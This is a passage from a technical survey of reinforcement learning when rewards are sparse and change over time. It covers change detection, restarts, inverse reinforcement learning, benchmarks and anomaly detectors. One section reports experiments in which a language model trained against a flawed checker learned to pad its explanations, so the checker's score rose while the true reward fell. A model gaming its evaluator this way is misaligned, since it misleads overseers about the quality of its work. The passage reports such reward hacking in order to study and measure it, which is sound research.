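de la Rosa and colleagues restart exploration but keep what the agent has learned. Their agent uses the Page–Hinkley test, which raises an alarm when the episode returns have drifted far enough from their running average. The agent then goes back to choosing moves at random and gradually does so less often, but it keeps its table of estimated returns. It also learns faster whenever an outcome differs greatly from its estimate.

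On the board where the goal swaps corners, this agent settled on average 136, 175 and 168 episodes after the first three changes, whereas ordinary Q-learning settled only after the first. The agent took 23,292 moves in all, compared with 40,684 for Q-learning. Its table still held high values for earlier goals at the end. But the second change returned the goal to its original corner, and the agent took longer to settle than after the first, so keeping old estimates evidently didn't make it easy to return to a familiar goal.

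A restart can also lose more reward than it gains. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that restarts on a fixed schedule often happen when none is needed. It instead proposes comparing the estimated total reward for the rest of the run with and without a restart, including the low rewards while the agent relearns. Near the end of a run, an agent might therefore keep an outdated policy because it has too little time left to benefit from a better one.

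### DARLING: separate episodes for detection

Gerogiannis and colleagues' algorithm, DARLING, can wrap around any learning algorithm designed for a fixed environment:

1. In most episodes, the learner runs as usual.
2. At regular intervals, DARLING runs a probing episode in which the agent chooses its actions at random.
3. DARLING stores the rewards and next states from probing episodes separately for each state, action and step of the episode. The learner never trains on them.
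4. After each new entry, a detector tests whether the average in that record has shifted.
5. If it has, DARLING resets the learner and deletes all the records.

The probing episodes are necessary because a good learner stops trying actions it estimates to be poor, so it would rarely detect an improvement in one of them. DARLING does not require the number of changes in advance.

With a suitable learner, DARLING's dynamic regret is at most of order √(S A H³ N_T T), ignoring logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode, N_T the number of changes and T the number of episodes. Gerogiannis and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do better than this order in the worst case. The average regret per episode shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer if the number of changes is fixed, but not if changes keep coming at a constant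 rate.

The guarantee isn't informative for a problem like the board. With 81 squares, four moves, eight steps and a change every 300 episodes, the expression gives a loss of about 23 per episode, but the agent can't lose more than 1. The proof also assumes that changes are far enough apart for the agent to collect the samples it needs to detect them. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026), which applies a similar design to problems without states, makes the same assumption. The proof for problems with states further assumes that random actions have at least some minimum chance of reaching every state at every step, which is false on the board because the agent can't reach the corner before its eighth move.

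Rare rewards also make probing unlikely to find the goal. Using the formula in the proof, an agent on the board would probe in only about one episode in 1,000 until its first restart, or about 50 times in a run of 50,000 episodes. A random episode has a 1 in 936 chance of reaching a given corner, so those 50 episodes have about a 5% chance of reaching the goal at least once.

DARLING did better in experiments than the theory would suggest, since almost all of the tests broke the assumptions of the proof. Gerogiannis and colleagues ran it for 50,000 episodes on ten simulated problems. The setting with the most frequent changes averaged 659, or one every 76 episodes. DARLING collected more reward than the competing methods in every setting with sudden changes and also did well with gradual drift. MASTER would have needed more than 10¹⁹ episodes before its detector could raise an alarm.

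It is less clear how much of DARLING's lead came from detecting changes. Its probing rule depends on the size of the problem, and about 50 probing episodes on the small board couldn't catch most of the 659 changes. The competing methods also used different underlying learners. Running DARLING's learner without restarts would separate the effect of the learner from the effect of detecting changes.

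### Changes in places the agent no longer visits

Suppose the top-left corner still gives a reward of 1, but the bottom-right corner now gives 5. An agent that always walks to the top left gets the same rewards as before. The divergence between its old and new observations is zero, so the delay formula gives an infinite wait.

Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, examine the same problem in machines. A robot may have a weakened joint that its current task doesn't use but its next task will. They call a change dormant if the current policy would produce the same distribution of observations with or without it. Passive observation then gives no information about the change, so the agent has to test the affected part deliberately. They study changes in how a machine responds, but the argument applies equally to rewards.

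Passive monitoring is sometimes enough to detect a change. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026) considers a controller that, when it works perfectly, leaves only random noise in a system's output. The changes the paper covers push the output above that noise, so the controller can detect them during normal operation. But an agent on the board gets no such signal from a corner it never visits.

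Deliberate tests work better if the agent knows where to look. Walking directly to the bottom-right corner takes eight moves and shows for certain whether that corner gives a reward, while finding out through random episodes would take hundreds of attempts. If the agent makes this walk once every 20 episodes, it gives up at most 5% of its reward and discovers the change within 20 episodes. But it would miss a new reward elsewhere on the board unless that square was on its route.

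### Corrections after the agent has acted

A user can report a change that the agent would otherwise miss. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that keeps a written memory of each user's preferences. If the memory doesn't settle what the user wants, the assistant asks before acting. The user can correct it afterward, and it then updates the memory. For example, an assistant that remembers "likes Coke" will fetch a Coke without asking until the user says they now prefer Sprite.

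They proved that these two kinds of feedback lead to very different numbers of mistakes. Suppose a user makes T requests and changes preferences at most K times, and the assistant's memory always seems to give a clear answer. Without feedback after acting, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to T, but with it the assistant makes at most one mistake per change, or K in total. If preferences change three times over 1,000 requests, the assistant makes at most three mistakes with this feedback and possibly hundreds without it.

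Questions before acting help with requests that are unclear from the start. If a share u of the requests is unclear and the assistant may ask k questions with m possible answers each, the total number of mistakes is of order

K + uT/mᵏ

With 1,000 requests, a fifth of them unclear, and two questions with four answers each, the second term is 12.5.

The proof that correction is necessary assumes that the assistant asks questions only when it is unsure. After the user's preference changes, the assistant is still sure of the old one, so it doesn't ask. An assistant that sometimes asked "Still Coke?" anyway could discover the change before needing a correction, but the questions would bother the user.

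The favourable result assumes that the user corrects the first mistake after each change and that the correction reveals the right action. If users correct only one mistake in ten, the assistant makes about ten mistakes per change. A failure on the board is also less informative than "I want Sprite". The agent learns that the top-left corner no longer gives a reward, but the goal could be on any of up to 79 other squares.

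### Inferring a changing reward from behaviour

People who rarely give feedback may still show what they want through their behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is good or nearly good at earning that reward. If an agent on the board could watch an expert who always takes a shortest route, it could infer from the expert's moving one step down or right that the goal was no longer in the top-left corner.

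*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) tested such a case on a 48-by-48 grid. A simulated expert chased a reward that jumped to a random square each time the expert collected it, which happened 48 times in 2,022 actions. The method located the reward correctly in each segment of the recording, and the inferred rewards predicted 94% of the expert's actions, though the expert was much more consistent than people are.

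The main difficulty, as with AIRL, is that many different rewards explain the same behaviour. Someone who walks from A to B may like B or dislike A. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that gives all the possibilities. If πₜ(a|s) is the probability that the person chooses action a in state s at time t, then every reward of the form

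rₜ(s, a) = log πₜ(a|s) + νₜ(s) − γ E[νₜ₊₁(s′)]

explains the behaviour, where νₜ can be any function of the state that is zero at the end. The last two terms resemble potential-based shaping, but here the potential can change over time. So even perfectly steady preferences have infinitely many explanations in which the reward keeps changing.

Shehab and colleagues choose the explanation with the fewest reward changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the recording, extending each interval for as long as one fixed reward can explain it, then starting a new one. They proved that this finds the minimum number of changes in reasonable computing time. However, the method needs the probability of each action at each moment, and estimating these probabilities takes many recordings in which the reward changes at the same times.

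Other methods assume a particular pattern of change. Dynamic inverse reinforcement learning (DIRL) treats the reward as a mixture of a few fixed maps of goals, with weights that vary smoothly. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) introduced HIQL, which assumes that an animal switches abruptly between separate rewards. The chance of a switch depends only on the current reward, so HIQL can't represent an animal that gives up after several disappointments.

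PRISM, a method that Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, propose, adds a memory. A small neural network reads the states and actions so far and gives each possible reward a probability. The method then updates these probabilities according to how well each reward explains the next action. Suppose the network gives a 70% chance that a mouse is looking for water and 30% that it is going home. If the mouse's next turn has a probability of 0.2 under the first goal and 0.8 under the second, the chance that it is going home rises to

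0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%

PRISM alternates between these calculations and refitting the rewards and the network until the results settle.

Sheng and colleagues applied PRISM to recordings of ten thirsty mice in a dark maze, where water was available at most once every 90 seconds. They set the number of goals to three, and PRISM found one for water, one for going home and one for exploring. It gave the mice's actual moves a typical probability of 52%, compared with 48% for the best earlier method they tested and 42% for a single fixed reward. In recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control, PRISM found four recognisable phases: approaching, grasping, carrying and idling. They chose four goals because the phases were easier to interpret, although predictions kept improving with more goals, up to the maximum of six.

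Sheng and colleagues also simulated an agent that became more likely to abandon its goal each time it hit a barrier. PRISM predicted the agent's behaviour best, with HIQL close behind. They write that PRISM also recovered both of the agent's goals with the smallest error, but their table shows that a method with a single fixed reward did better on one of them, with an error of 2.06 against PRISM's 2.40.

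PRISM needs complete recordings, a limited number of distinct states and a model of how actions change the state, so it can't yet warn a running agent that a user's goal has changed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes a method that can track a changing reward as data arrive. It updates its estimate with a constant step size instead of a shrinking one, which is another way to forget old data gradually. For example, a running average that moves 5% of the way to each new observation gives old observations the same relative weights as γ = 0.95.

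### Choosing a response

Gradual forgetting works well when feedback is frequent and the reward drifts in steps too small to trigger an alarm. Restarting works well when large changes are separated by long stable periods, because the agent can use all the feedback from each period. The restart comes too late if the reward changes again before the detector raises an alarm. A policy that normally succeeds 90% of the time could easily follow a preference that changes every 200 episodes, but one that succeeds 5% of the time probably could not.

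Both responses also apply to a buffer of old successes. A restart would empty the buffer, while discounting would lower each stored return as it ages. With a discount of 1% per episode, it would take 126 episodes for an eight-move walk to the old corner to rank below a new 20-move success.

A model of the change works best when the reward keeps returning to a few known forms. On the board with the swapping corners, an agent could learn a reliable route to each corner and switch routes after a single failure, losing one episode per swap. Over 1,500 episodes with four swaps, its dynamic regret would be about 1.9, plus whatever it lost while learning the two routes, compared with 287 for the agent that always walks to the top left. If an evaluator judged only one attempt in ten, the agent would lose about ten episodes per swap, still far fewer than it would lose by relearning the route. But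 if the goal moved to a third corner, the agent would switch back and forth between two routes that no longer earned reward, unless it also had a rule for deciding when neither model fits.

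## How these methods are tested

A fair test scores the agent by the true reward, even on attempts where the agent gets no feedback. In a simulation, researchers can compute the true reward for every attempt and hide most of it from the agent. They usually can't compute it when the evaluators are human, so most experiments use programs as evaluators instead.

### What an average hides

Most papers report the average return under the true reward, which can hide poor performance after a change. For example, suppose one agent has a return of 0.70 in each of 1,000 episodes, while another has 0.80 in 900 episodes and −0.20 in the 100 that follow a change. Both average 0.70, because 0.9 × 0.80 − 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.70.

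Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, recommend reporting the whole curve. Their survey covers agents that adapt through the history in their input while their parameters stay fixed, but most of their measures suit any agent:

- the total return over a set number of episodes after a change
- the time until the return is close to the best possible
- the recovery time when an earlier task comes back
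- how often the agent detects real changes, how late, and with how many false alarms

They also suggest adding outdated records to the agent's history on purpose and measuring how far its return falls. The same test would work on an imitation buffer such as DIRECT's, where it would show how much old successes slow retraining.

Recovery times can mislead if some runs never recover. Suppose one method recovers after 100 episodes in two runs out of ten and never in the other eight, while another takes 200 episodes but recovers every time. An average over the runs that recovered favours the unreliable method.

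Researchers should also count how episodes end. On the lava maps, an average return of −5 could mean either that the agent always reaches the target after 55 moves, or that half its attempts take the best route and the other half end in lava after two moves. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of scoring robot behaviour. It reports that results so far are consistent across the benchmarks that check safety separately from success: policies that complete more tasks aren't safer.

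### Accurate reward models that train bad policies

Researchers can also compare a learned reward directly with the true one. Yu and colleagues describe a measure called EPIC, which removes any difference due to potential-based shaping and then correlates the two rewards. The resulting distance gives an upper bound on how much worse a policy trained on one reward can be under the other. STARC, a later family of measures, also gives a lower bound. Unlike judging a reward model by the policy it trains, these comparisons aren't affected by flaws in the training algorithm. But they require the true reward, and after a change point they require the new one.

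More often, researchers report how many recorded comparisons a reward model predicts correctly. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out an error that this measure can't detect. If a model adds the same amount to the reward at every step, the extra cancels out whenever the two clips being compared have the same length. On the board with one rewarded square, a model that is 0.2 too high everywhere would predict such comparisons as well as the true reward does. But with γ = 0.9, it would make endless wandering worth 2.0 and the shortest route to the corner only 1.62.

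Recorded data also don't include the behavior a policy develops once it trains on the reward model, which is why Hong and colleagues' reward model failed when it was kept frozen, even though it was accurate. Occasional errors do less harm when people use the scores only to choose among existing recordings, but accuracy still depends on the recordings. In Wan and colleagues' survey, one verifier's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between real and simulated video of the same tasks.

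They propose scoring the first and last versions of a policy twice, once with the verifier it trained on and once with a panel of verifiers it never trained on:

share of the gain that transfers = Δ_panel / Δ_training

If the training verifier's score rises from 0.50 to 0.90 and the panel's from 0.50 to 0.60, the share of the gain that also appears in the panel's score is 0.10 / 0.40, or a quarter. A negative share means the panel's score fell while the policy's learned reward rose. When Wan and colleagues wrote, nobody had built a shared benchmark of this kind for robots. Such a benchmark would also need care when rewards change, because a panel fitted before the goal moved would still score every walk to the old corner as a success.

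### Training with an exact checker alongside

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) introduces a task where a program can compute the true reward for every answer. A set of written rules decides whether to allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations. There are 124,416 possible combinations of feature values. A language model explains a decision by citing features, and the program works out which features determined it. The true reward is high if the model cites all of those features and few others.

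They then made faulty checkers and trained a model with about four billion parameters against each one for 150 steps, while the exact checker scored every answer in parallel. Before training, they also measured each checker's selection error, which is how often it prefers the worse of two explanations. All runs started from a true reward of 0.731:

| Checker used for training | Selection error | True reward after training |
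|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| One rule missing | 0.042 for the most important rule | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| 15% chance of misreading each feature | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Checks only that the cited features are sufficient | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

Without its most important rule, the checker made the wrong decision in 10.1% of the 124,416 cases, but it chose the worse explanation only 4.2% of the time. Training against checkers with a missing rule did no measurable harm. Scores from these checkers ended at 0.62 and 0.46, low enough that anyone watching only the learned reward would have wrongly concluded that training had gone badly.

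The sufficiency checker had the opposite fault. Citing extra features never makes an explanation less sufficient, so the model learned to pad its answers. In one case it cited eight features when only three mattered. In one run the checker's score on new cases reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The checker that looked only at the decision soon gave every answer the maximum score. In 137 of the 150 steps, all the answers in a group had the same score, so the model learned nothing.

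A reward model can be wrong about many cases and still be useful, as long as it ranks the policy's attempts correctly. A missing rule resembles a small change in the task that the reward model hasn't been updated for. Moving the goal to the opposite corner is a different kind of change because it reverses the ranking.

Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a formula for the harm a checker does:

lost true reward ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a learning signal

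Here β was 1.81 for checkers that overrate explanations on average and 0.77 for those that underrate them. With a selection error of 0.2 and a signal in half the steps, the loss would be 0.18 for an overrating checker and 0.08 for an underrating one. These β values were fitted after the runs and didn't hold up when the software was rewritten and other settings were tried. The sufficiency checker caused a loss in all ten new comparisons, but it was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally. Overrating was again worse than underrating. The experiments cover one kind of task and no model above four billion parameters.

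In tests on real access policies, the padded model had the highest overall score of any version. It cited nearly every feature, so it missed few of the important ones, and on those policies this outweighed its lack of precision. Combining two measures into one score can therefore obscure a fault, even when the score is exact.

### Simulated teachers

*B-Pref* provides six programs that compare pairs of clips in place of a person. Each knows the true reward, and all but one have a single human weakness:

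| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Prefers the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stoc | Usually does so, for example 73% of the time if the totals differ by 1 |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Declines to answer if both totals are low |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives less weight to earlier steps, so a reward ten steps before the end counts 35% |

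The benchmark has two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. An agent's score is its true return divided by the return of an agent trained on the true reward. The two methods tested, PEBBLE and a PPO version of Christiano and colleagues' method, often did poorly with the teachers that could give wrong answers. On a four-legged walking task, the Skip and Equal teachers were more useful than the perfect Oracle teacher.

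The main results are averages over the middle half of ten runs. This keeps one freak run from distorting the comparison, but a method that fails completely in two runs out of ten can score as well as one that never fails. (The supplement gives ordinary means too.)

All four tasks have dense rewards, and *B-Pref* leaves sparse ones to future work. The same teachers would help little on the board. If a random policy reaches the corner once in 936 attempts, 99.8% of pairs of attempts contain no success. For those pairs, Skip would give no answer, Equal would label the pair a tie, and Oracle would have to choose between two totals of zero.

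### Summed reward or regret

A person watching those two failed attempts could easily prefer the one that headed towards the corner. Knox and colleagues argue that people judge a clip less by the reward it collects than by its regret. Regret here means the return that the clip's moves gave up compared with the best possible moves, not a loss added up over a whole training run. For a clip σ under the true reward,

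regret(σ) = Σₜ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)]

where V* is the best possible return from a state and Q* is the best possible return after taking a given action there. On the board with γ = 0.9, a first step towards the corner has a regret of 0, and a first step away has a regret of 0.478 − 0.387 = 0.09. Both steps earn zero reward, so a teacher that adds up rewards can't tell them apart.

To test this, Knox and colleagues taught people the rules and rewards of a delivery-van game, then asked them to compare short clips. They collected 1,812 usable preferences from 50 people. The regret model had a prediction loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people actually made, so neither model predicted individual answers well. Both models led to near-optimal policies with enough data, but the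 regret model did so more often with the small datasets that rare feedback provides.

The dispute matters more when the goal changes. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, a 2023 follow-up, examines what happens when people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes summed reward. The algorithm learns the advantage of each move and treats it as the reward. On the board, the advantage is zero for the best moves on each square and negative for the others, which guides the agent from every square. But when the goal moves to the opposite corner, the true reward changes at only two squares while the advantages change almost everywhere, so the model has far more to relearn.

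A simulated teacher that bases its feedback on regret needs access to the best action in every state. This could make a sparse task look much easier than it would be with a person who doesn't know how to solve it.

Comparing whole attempts can avoid the dispute. The two models give the same preferences if both attempts start in the same state, reach an end state and involve no chance. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) compares whole attempts partly to avoid errors in the assumed preference model, although its preferences are also simulated.

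People don't follow either model consistently. In Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues' *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), people's choices came close to whichever model the researchers wanted when they were trained in that model or shown the relevant numbers on screen. Rewording the question sometimes worked too. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers could see each clip's total reward, but in some comparisons most of them chose the lower-scoring clip because the robot in the other clip looked clumsy.

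### What simulated drift leaves out

None of B-Pref's teachers changes over time, but researchers could add drift by varying the teachers' settings during a run. For example, gradually raising Skip's threshold would make its answers rarer, so one teacher could give feedback that is both sparse and non-stationary.

When experiments do simulate drift, researchers usually schedule it in advance. Son and colleagues replaced one reward model with another at a set step, regardless of what the language model wrote. Real evaluators react to the agent, as Cobot's users and the virtual dog's trainers did. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study with videos of self-driving cars, in which people's preferences also depended on what they believed the car could do. Those beliefs could easily change as people watched the car improve.

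Changing a simulated person's preferences on a timetable also makes the cause of a change clearer than it would be with real people. The experimenter knows whether an odd answer is a mistake or a new preference, but can't be sure in recordings of real people such as Pref-GUIDE's.

### Benchmarks with scheduled reward changes

*NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a general toolkit for testing agents in environments that change. The experimenter chooses when a change happens, how large it is and whether the agent is told. In a pole-balancing task with continuous changes, one planning algorithm averaged a score of 703 when it was told about changes and 149 when it wasn't. However, the adjustable settings Keplinger and colleagues list are physical, such as gravity, mass and the chance of slipping, and don't include the reward.

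Other researchers have built their own tests with changing rewards:

- *Non-Stationary Functional Bilevel Optimization* (2026) uses pole balancing with a reward of 1 while the pole's angle is within a certain range. The range shifts gradually from (−0.2095, 0.06) to (−0.06, 0.2095) radians.
- *Pausing Policy Learning in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2024) rewards two simulated robots for matching a target speed that rises and falls as a sine wave.
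- Gerogiannis and colleagues use a river with two long branches. The ends pay 1 and 0.95, and these rewards swap places. In a chain of rooms, they lower the reward at the far end from 1 to 0.6 and raise an easier one from 0.1 to 1.
- *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* generates random problems that move towards a new random target, at a rate set by a variation budget. It also includes a task designed to make exploration hard.

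Some of these tests require little adaptation. In the pole-balancing task, angles within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of upright earn the full reward throughout, so an agent that keeps the pole in that range never needs to adapt. In the river task, an agent that always swims to the same end gets at least 95% of the best end reward. Reporting the score of the best fixed policy would show how little adaptation these two tasks require. By contrast, on the board with the swapping corners, a fixed policy that walks to one corner succeeds only about half the time.

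The chain of rooms and the river come closest to combining rare and changing rewards, since the agent has to travel a long way to reach the best ones, but neither test varies how often an evaluator responds. Run and Ding propose a benchmark in which only the reward switches and everything the agent observes stays the same, but they report no results.

### Varying rarity and speed together

None of the experiments described here varies both how rare the feedback is and how fast the reward changes. The board with the swapping corners would be a cheap place to start. The table gives the number of judged attempts between changes:

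| Attempts judged | Change every 30,000 episodes | Every 3,000 | Every 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30,000 | 3,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 10 | 3,000 | 300 | 30 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 30 | 3 |

A fourth column with no changes would show how much harm rare feedback does by itself. Li and Li's lower bound depends on the ratio of change to feedback, so if the runs are equally long, it gives the same minimum loss for all three conditions with 300 judgements between changes. But their theory covers problems without states. An agent on the board also needs practice to learn a new route, and it gets 100 times as much practice between changes in the slowest of these conditions as in the fastest.

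The grid should be repeated on a larger board, where successes are rarer. A few more runs could move the goal to new squares instead of back to old ones, and make the new reward larger or smaller than the old one. The change in reward size matters for ranked buffers such as DIRECT's.

Each learned-reward method needs several baselines that receive the same feedback:

- the same learning algorithm without a learned reward
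- the learned reward, frozen after the first change
- the learned reward, retrained on all past feedback
- the learned reward, retrained on recent feedback only
- an agent that learns of each change and clears its old data
- a new agent that starts from scratch after each change

An agent that receives the true reward at every step would show the best result one could reasonably expect.

Researchers need about 30 runs of each method per condition to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a method that recovers 90% of the time from one that recovers 60% of the time, so ten would be too few. With twelve conditions and seven agents, that makes 2,520 runs for one method's baselines, which is feasible on a board this small. Researchers should use the same change points for every method within a run, and vary their timing between runs so that nobody can tune a method to a fixed schedule.

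The grid would still rely on a simulated evaluator. A small study could measure real drift by asking people to repeat some comparisons after a minute and others after an hour. If people only made random errors, 10% of the time, 18% of repeated answers would differ from the originals after either interval. More disagreement after an hour than after a minute would suggest that their preferences, or their way of judging, had changed.

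## What counts as normal behaviour when the reward changes

Unlike researchers who schedule a change in the reward, the operators of a working agent often don't know when one has happened. They may rely on an anomaly detector, a program that learns what normal data look like and flags data that differ. But an agent has to behave differently to succeed after the reward changes, so the operators need a definition of "normal" that allows for this.

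### What earlier detectors looked for

*Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller, Illium and colleagues, 2022) argues that most detectors built for reinforcement learning solve older pattern-recognition problems, using the agent only as a source of data. For example, *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) tries to detect game images with random noise, images altered to mislead the agent, and images from a different game. Its detector evaluates each image separately and ignores their order.

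Müller and colleagues object that an ordinary image-recognition model could probably spot a picture from the wrong game, and that developers can train agents to tolerate noise. They prefer tests with anomalies that belong to the environment, such as a driverless car's first encounter with road workers. They also consider non-stationarity one of the main challenges for future detectors.

Müller and colleagues also worry that generalising conflicts with detecting unfamiliar situations. An agent generalises well if it ignores whatever doesn't affect its task, but a self-driving car that ignores the scenery beside a motorway may also ignore signs of a forest fire. Similarly, an agent that keeps training after deployment can adapt to a new situation without anyone finding out that the situation was new. They want agents that act sensibly in unfamiliar situations and still report them. When they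 wrote, it was an open question whether methods that improve generalisation make detection worse.

### Familiar and unfamiliar contexts

Their formal definition starts from a context c, such as dry roads or icy ones. The context determines which states the agent can meet and how its actions change them:

M(c) = {T_c, S_c}

Here S_c is the set of states and T_c is the transition rule. Every context is either normal or anomalous, and the detector needs a score p such that

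p(c) > p(c′) for every normal c and every anomalous c′

The context can change during an episode, and the detector has to infer the current context from what the agent encounters.

People have to decide which contexts are normal before they can apply the definition. Counting how often each context occurs may not be enough. If it snows on one day in 100 and mud covers the camera on one day in 20, a score based on frequency would rank mud as more normal than snow.

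Müller and colleagues also list six requirements for future tests:

1. There are enough normal data to learn from, but few or no examples of anomalies.
2. Anomalies have a meaning in the environment, and an unusual rate of change can itself be an anomaly.
3. The agent gets no reward after deployment, because computing one may require human supervision.
4. The detector may train alongside the agent or afterwards, and may or may not have access to the agent's internal activations.
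5. False alarms, missed anomalies and detection delays are all kept low.
6. The system has a planned response to an alarm, such as switching to a more cautious policy or handing control to a person.

Their contexts don't include a reward function. On the board with the swapping corners, the squares and moves are the same wherever the goal is, so both positions of the goal belong to a single context. Adding the reward gives each corner its own context:

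M(c) = {T_c, S_c, R_c}

When the reward changes, people also have to decide which rewards are normal. They might accept a goal in either corner but treat a goal in any other square as an anomaly. They might also accept the goal switching corners every 300 episodes, but not after ten.

With the reward included, the third requirement can make a change impossible to detect. If every attempt lasts eight moves and the agent keeps its old policy, moving the goal has no effect on the states, actions or transitions, so a detector that receives only these cannot detect the change. It would also need either some rewards or observations of someone who knows where the goal is. Müller and colleagues exclude the case where rewards are available, partly because comparing rewards from before and after deployment already works well. An evaluator who judges one attempt in ten falls between that case and the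 case with no rewards.

### When the goal moves

Suppose a detector has learned from an agent that moved towards the top-left corner 98% of the time. The detector measures the surprise of each move as −log of its probability, which is 0.02 for a move towards that corner and 3.91 for a move away. The goal then moves to the bottom right. An agent that adapts makes eight moves away from the old corner, for a total surprise of 31.3 and a return of 0.48. An agent that doesn't adapt has a total surprise of 0.16 and a return of zero. Any alarm threshold between those totals flags the successful agent and passes the failing one. A discriminator trained on old successes would make the same mistake.

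| Reward | Behaviour | Likely explanation | Result from a detector trained on old behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The agent works as before | No alarm, correctly |
| Unchanged | Changed | The agent has a fault, or has found another good route | Alarm, correctly if there is a fault |
| Changed | Unchanged | The agent still pursues the old goal | No alarm, wrongly |
| Changed | Changed | The agent has adapted, or has a fault | Alarm, wrongly if the agent has adapted |

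The evaluator can tell many of these cases apart by judging a few attempts. An agent that moves at random rarely reaches a given corner, so if the evaluator sees a success soon after an alarm, the agent has probably adapted. An agent that still pursues the old goal doesn't trigger an alarm, so the evaluator also has to judge some attempts routinely, without waiting for one.

### Normal as frequent

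Many detectors treat behaviour or observations as normal if they resemble most of the earlier data. Zhang, Sun and colleagues' detector uses the activations f(s) that the policy network computes from an image just before it chooses an action. For each action a, they calculate the average activations μₐ and the covariance Σₐ, which describes how the activations vary together. An image's distance from normal is

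M(s) = minₐ (f(s) − μₐ)ᵀ Σₐ⁻¹ (f(s) − μₐ)

If the activations follow a bell curve, statistical tables give a suitable threshold. For 50 activations and a false-alarm target of 5%, the threshold is 67.5. A robust version estimates μₐ and Σₐ from only the most tightly clustered data, so that outlying images don't distort them.

Both versions were tested on six Atari games, with anomalies making up half of the images, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the agent played Breakout and the anomalies came from Asterix, the robust version was right 90.6% of the time and the standard version 50.4%. But when the agent played Asterix and the anomalies came from Space Invaders, the robust version was right only 46.4% of the time.

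A changed reward doesn't affect this detector as long as the images and the policy network stay the same. If the agent retrains, its activations change, and the stored averages may no longer match them, even for familiar images.

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) instead introduces DEXTER, a detector of unusual patterns over time. DEXTER computes statistics from the last ten observations, such as the number of peaks and how strongly each value depends on earlier ones. It scores these statistics with an isolation forest, a set of random trees that repeatedly split the data. Unusual data take fewer splits to separate from the rest, so they get a higher anomaly score.

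One version of DEXTER adds up these scores with the CUSUM rule:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā)

Aₜ is the current anomaly score and Ā is the average score on normal data. The threshold for C has a target false alarm rate of 1% of normal episodes.

In the main tests, the observations or states were noisy from the start. At a random moment, each noise value began to depend on earlier ones, much as a smudge on a camera lens causes a run of related errors. With noisy observations in a pole-balancing task, DEXTER scored anomalous steps above normal ones 81% to 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading earlier detector, which compares each new state with a prediction, did so 51% to 62% of the time. With the CUSUM rule added to both, DEXTER took an average of 13 to 23 steps to detect the change, and the earlier detector took 79 to 199.

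The earlier detector was better at detecting severe changes in how the pole and cart moved. It needed one to three steps on average, while DEXTER needed at least 50. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two detectors.

The DEXTER paper's definition of an anomaly covers changes to observations and transitions but not to rewards. On the board, DEXTER could flag an agent that starts walking down and right, because its coordinates would follow a new pattern. It would probably miss an agent that keeps walking to the old corner after the reward moves, because that agent's coordinates would follow the usual pattern.

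### Normal as pursuing the usual goal

A familiar goal can justify an unfamiliar route, for example when roadworks close the usual one. Oh and Iyengar (2019), in *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore infer a reward function from someone's past trips and check whether new trips earn a high reward under it. The score for an action a in state s is

n(s, a) = (r̄(s, a) − r̄) / σ

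where r̄(s, a) is the average of ten reward estimates, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all observations. A score below −2 counts as an anomaly. A more cautious version also requires the ten estimates to roughly agree.

They tested this on GPS records from ten people, with other people's trips mixed in as most of the anomalies. Performance is measured by F₁, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of anomalies found):

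F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When 10% of the trips were anomalies, the cautious version had an F₁ of 0.50, compared with 0.31 for the best existing method tested. On records from 442 taxi drivers, where the anomalies were unusually long trips cut to a normal length, the simpler version did slightly better, with an F₁ of 0.70 against 0.68.

If one of the ten people moved house, every trip to the new home could score badly. Oh and Iyengar suggest updating the inferred reward as new data arrive, but they don't test this on people whose goals change.

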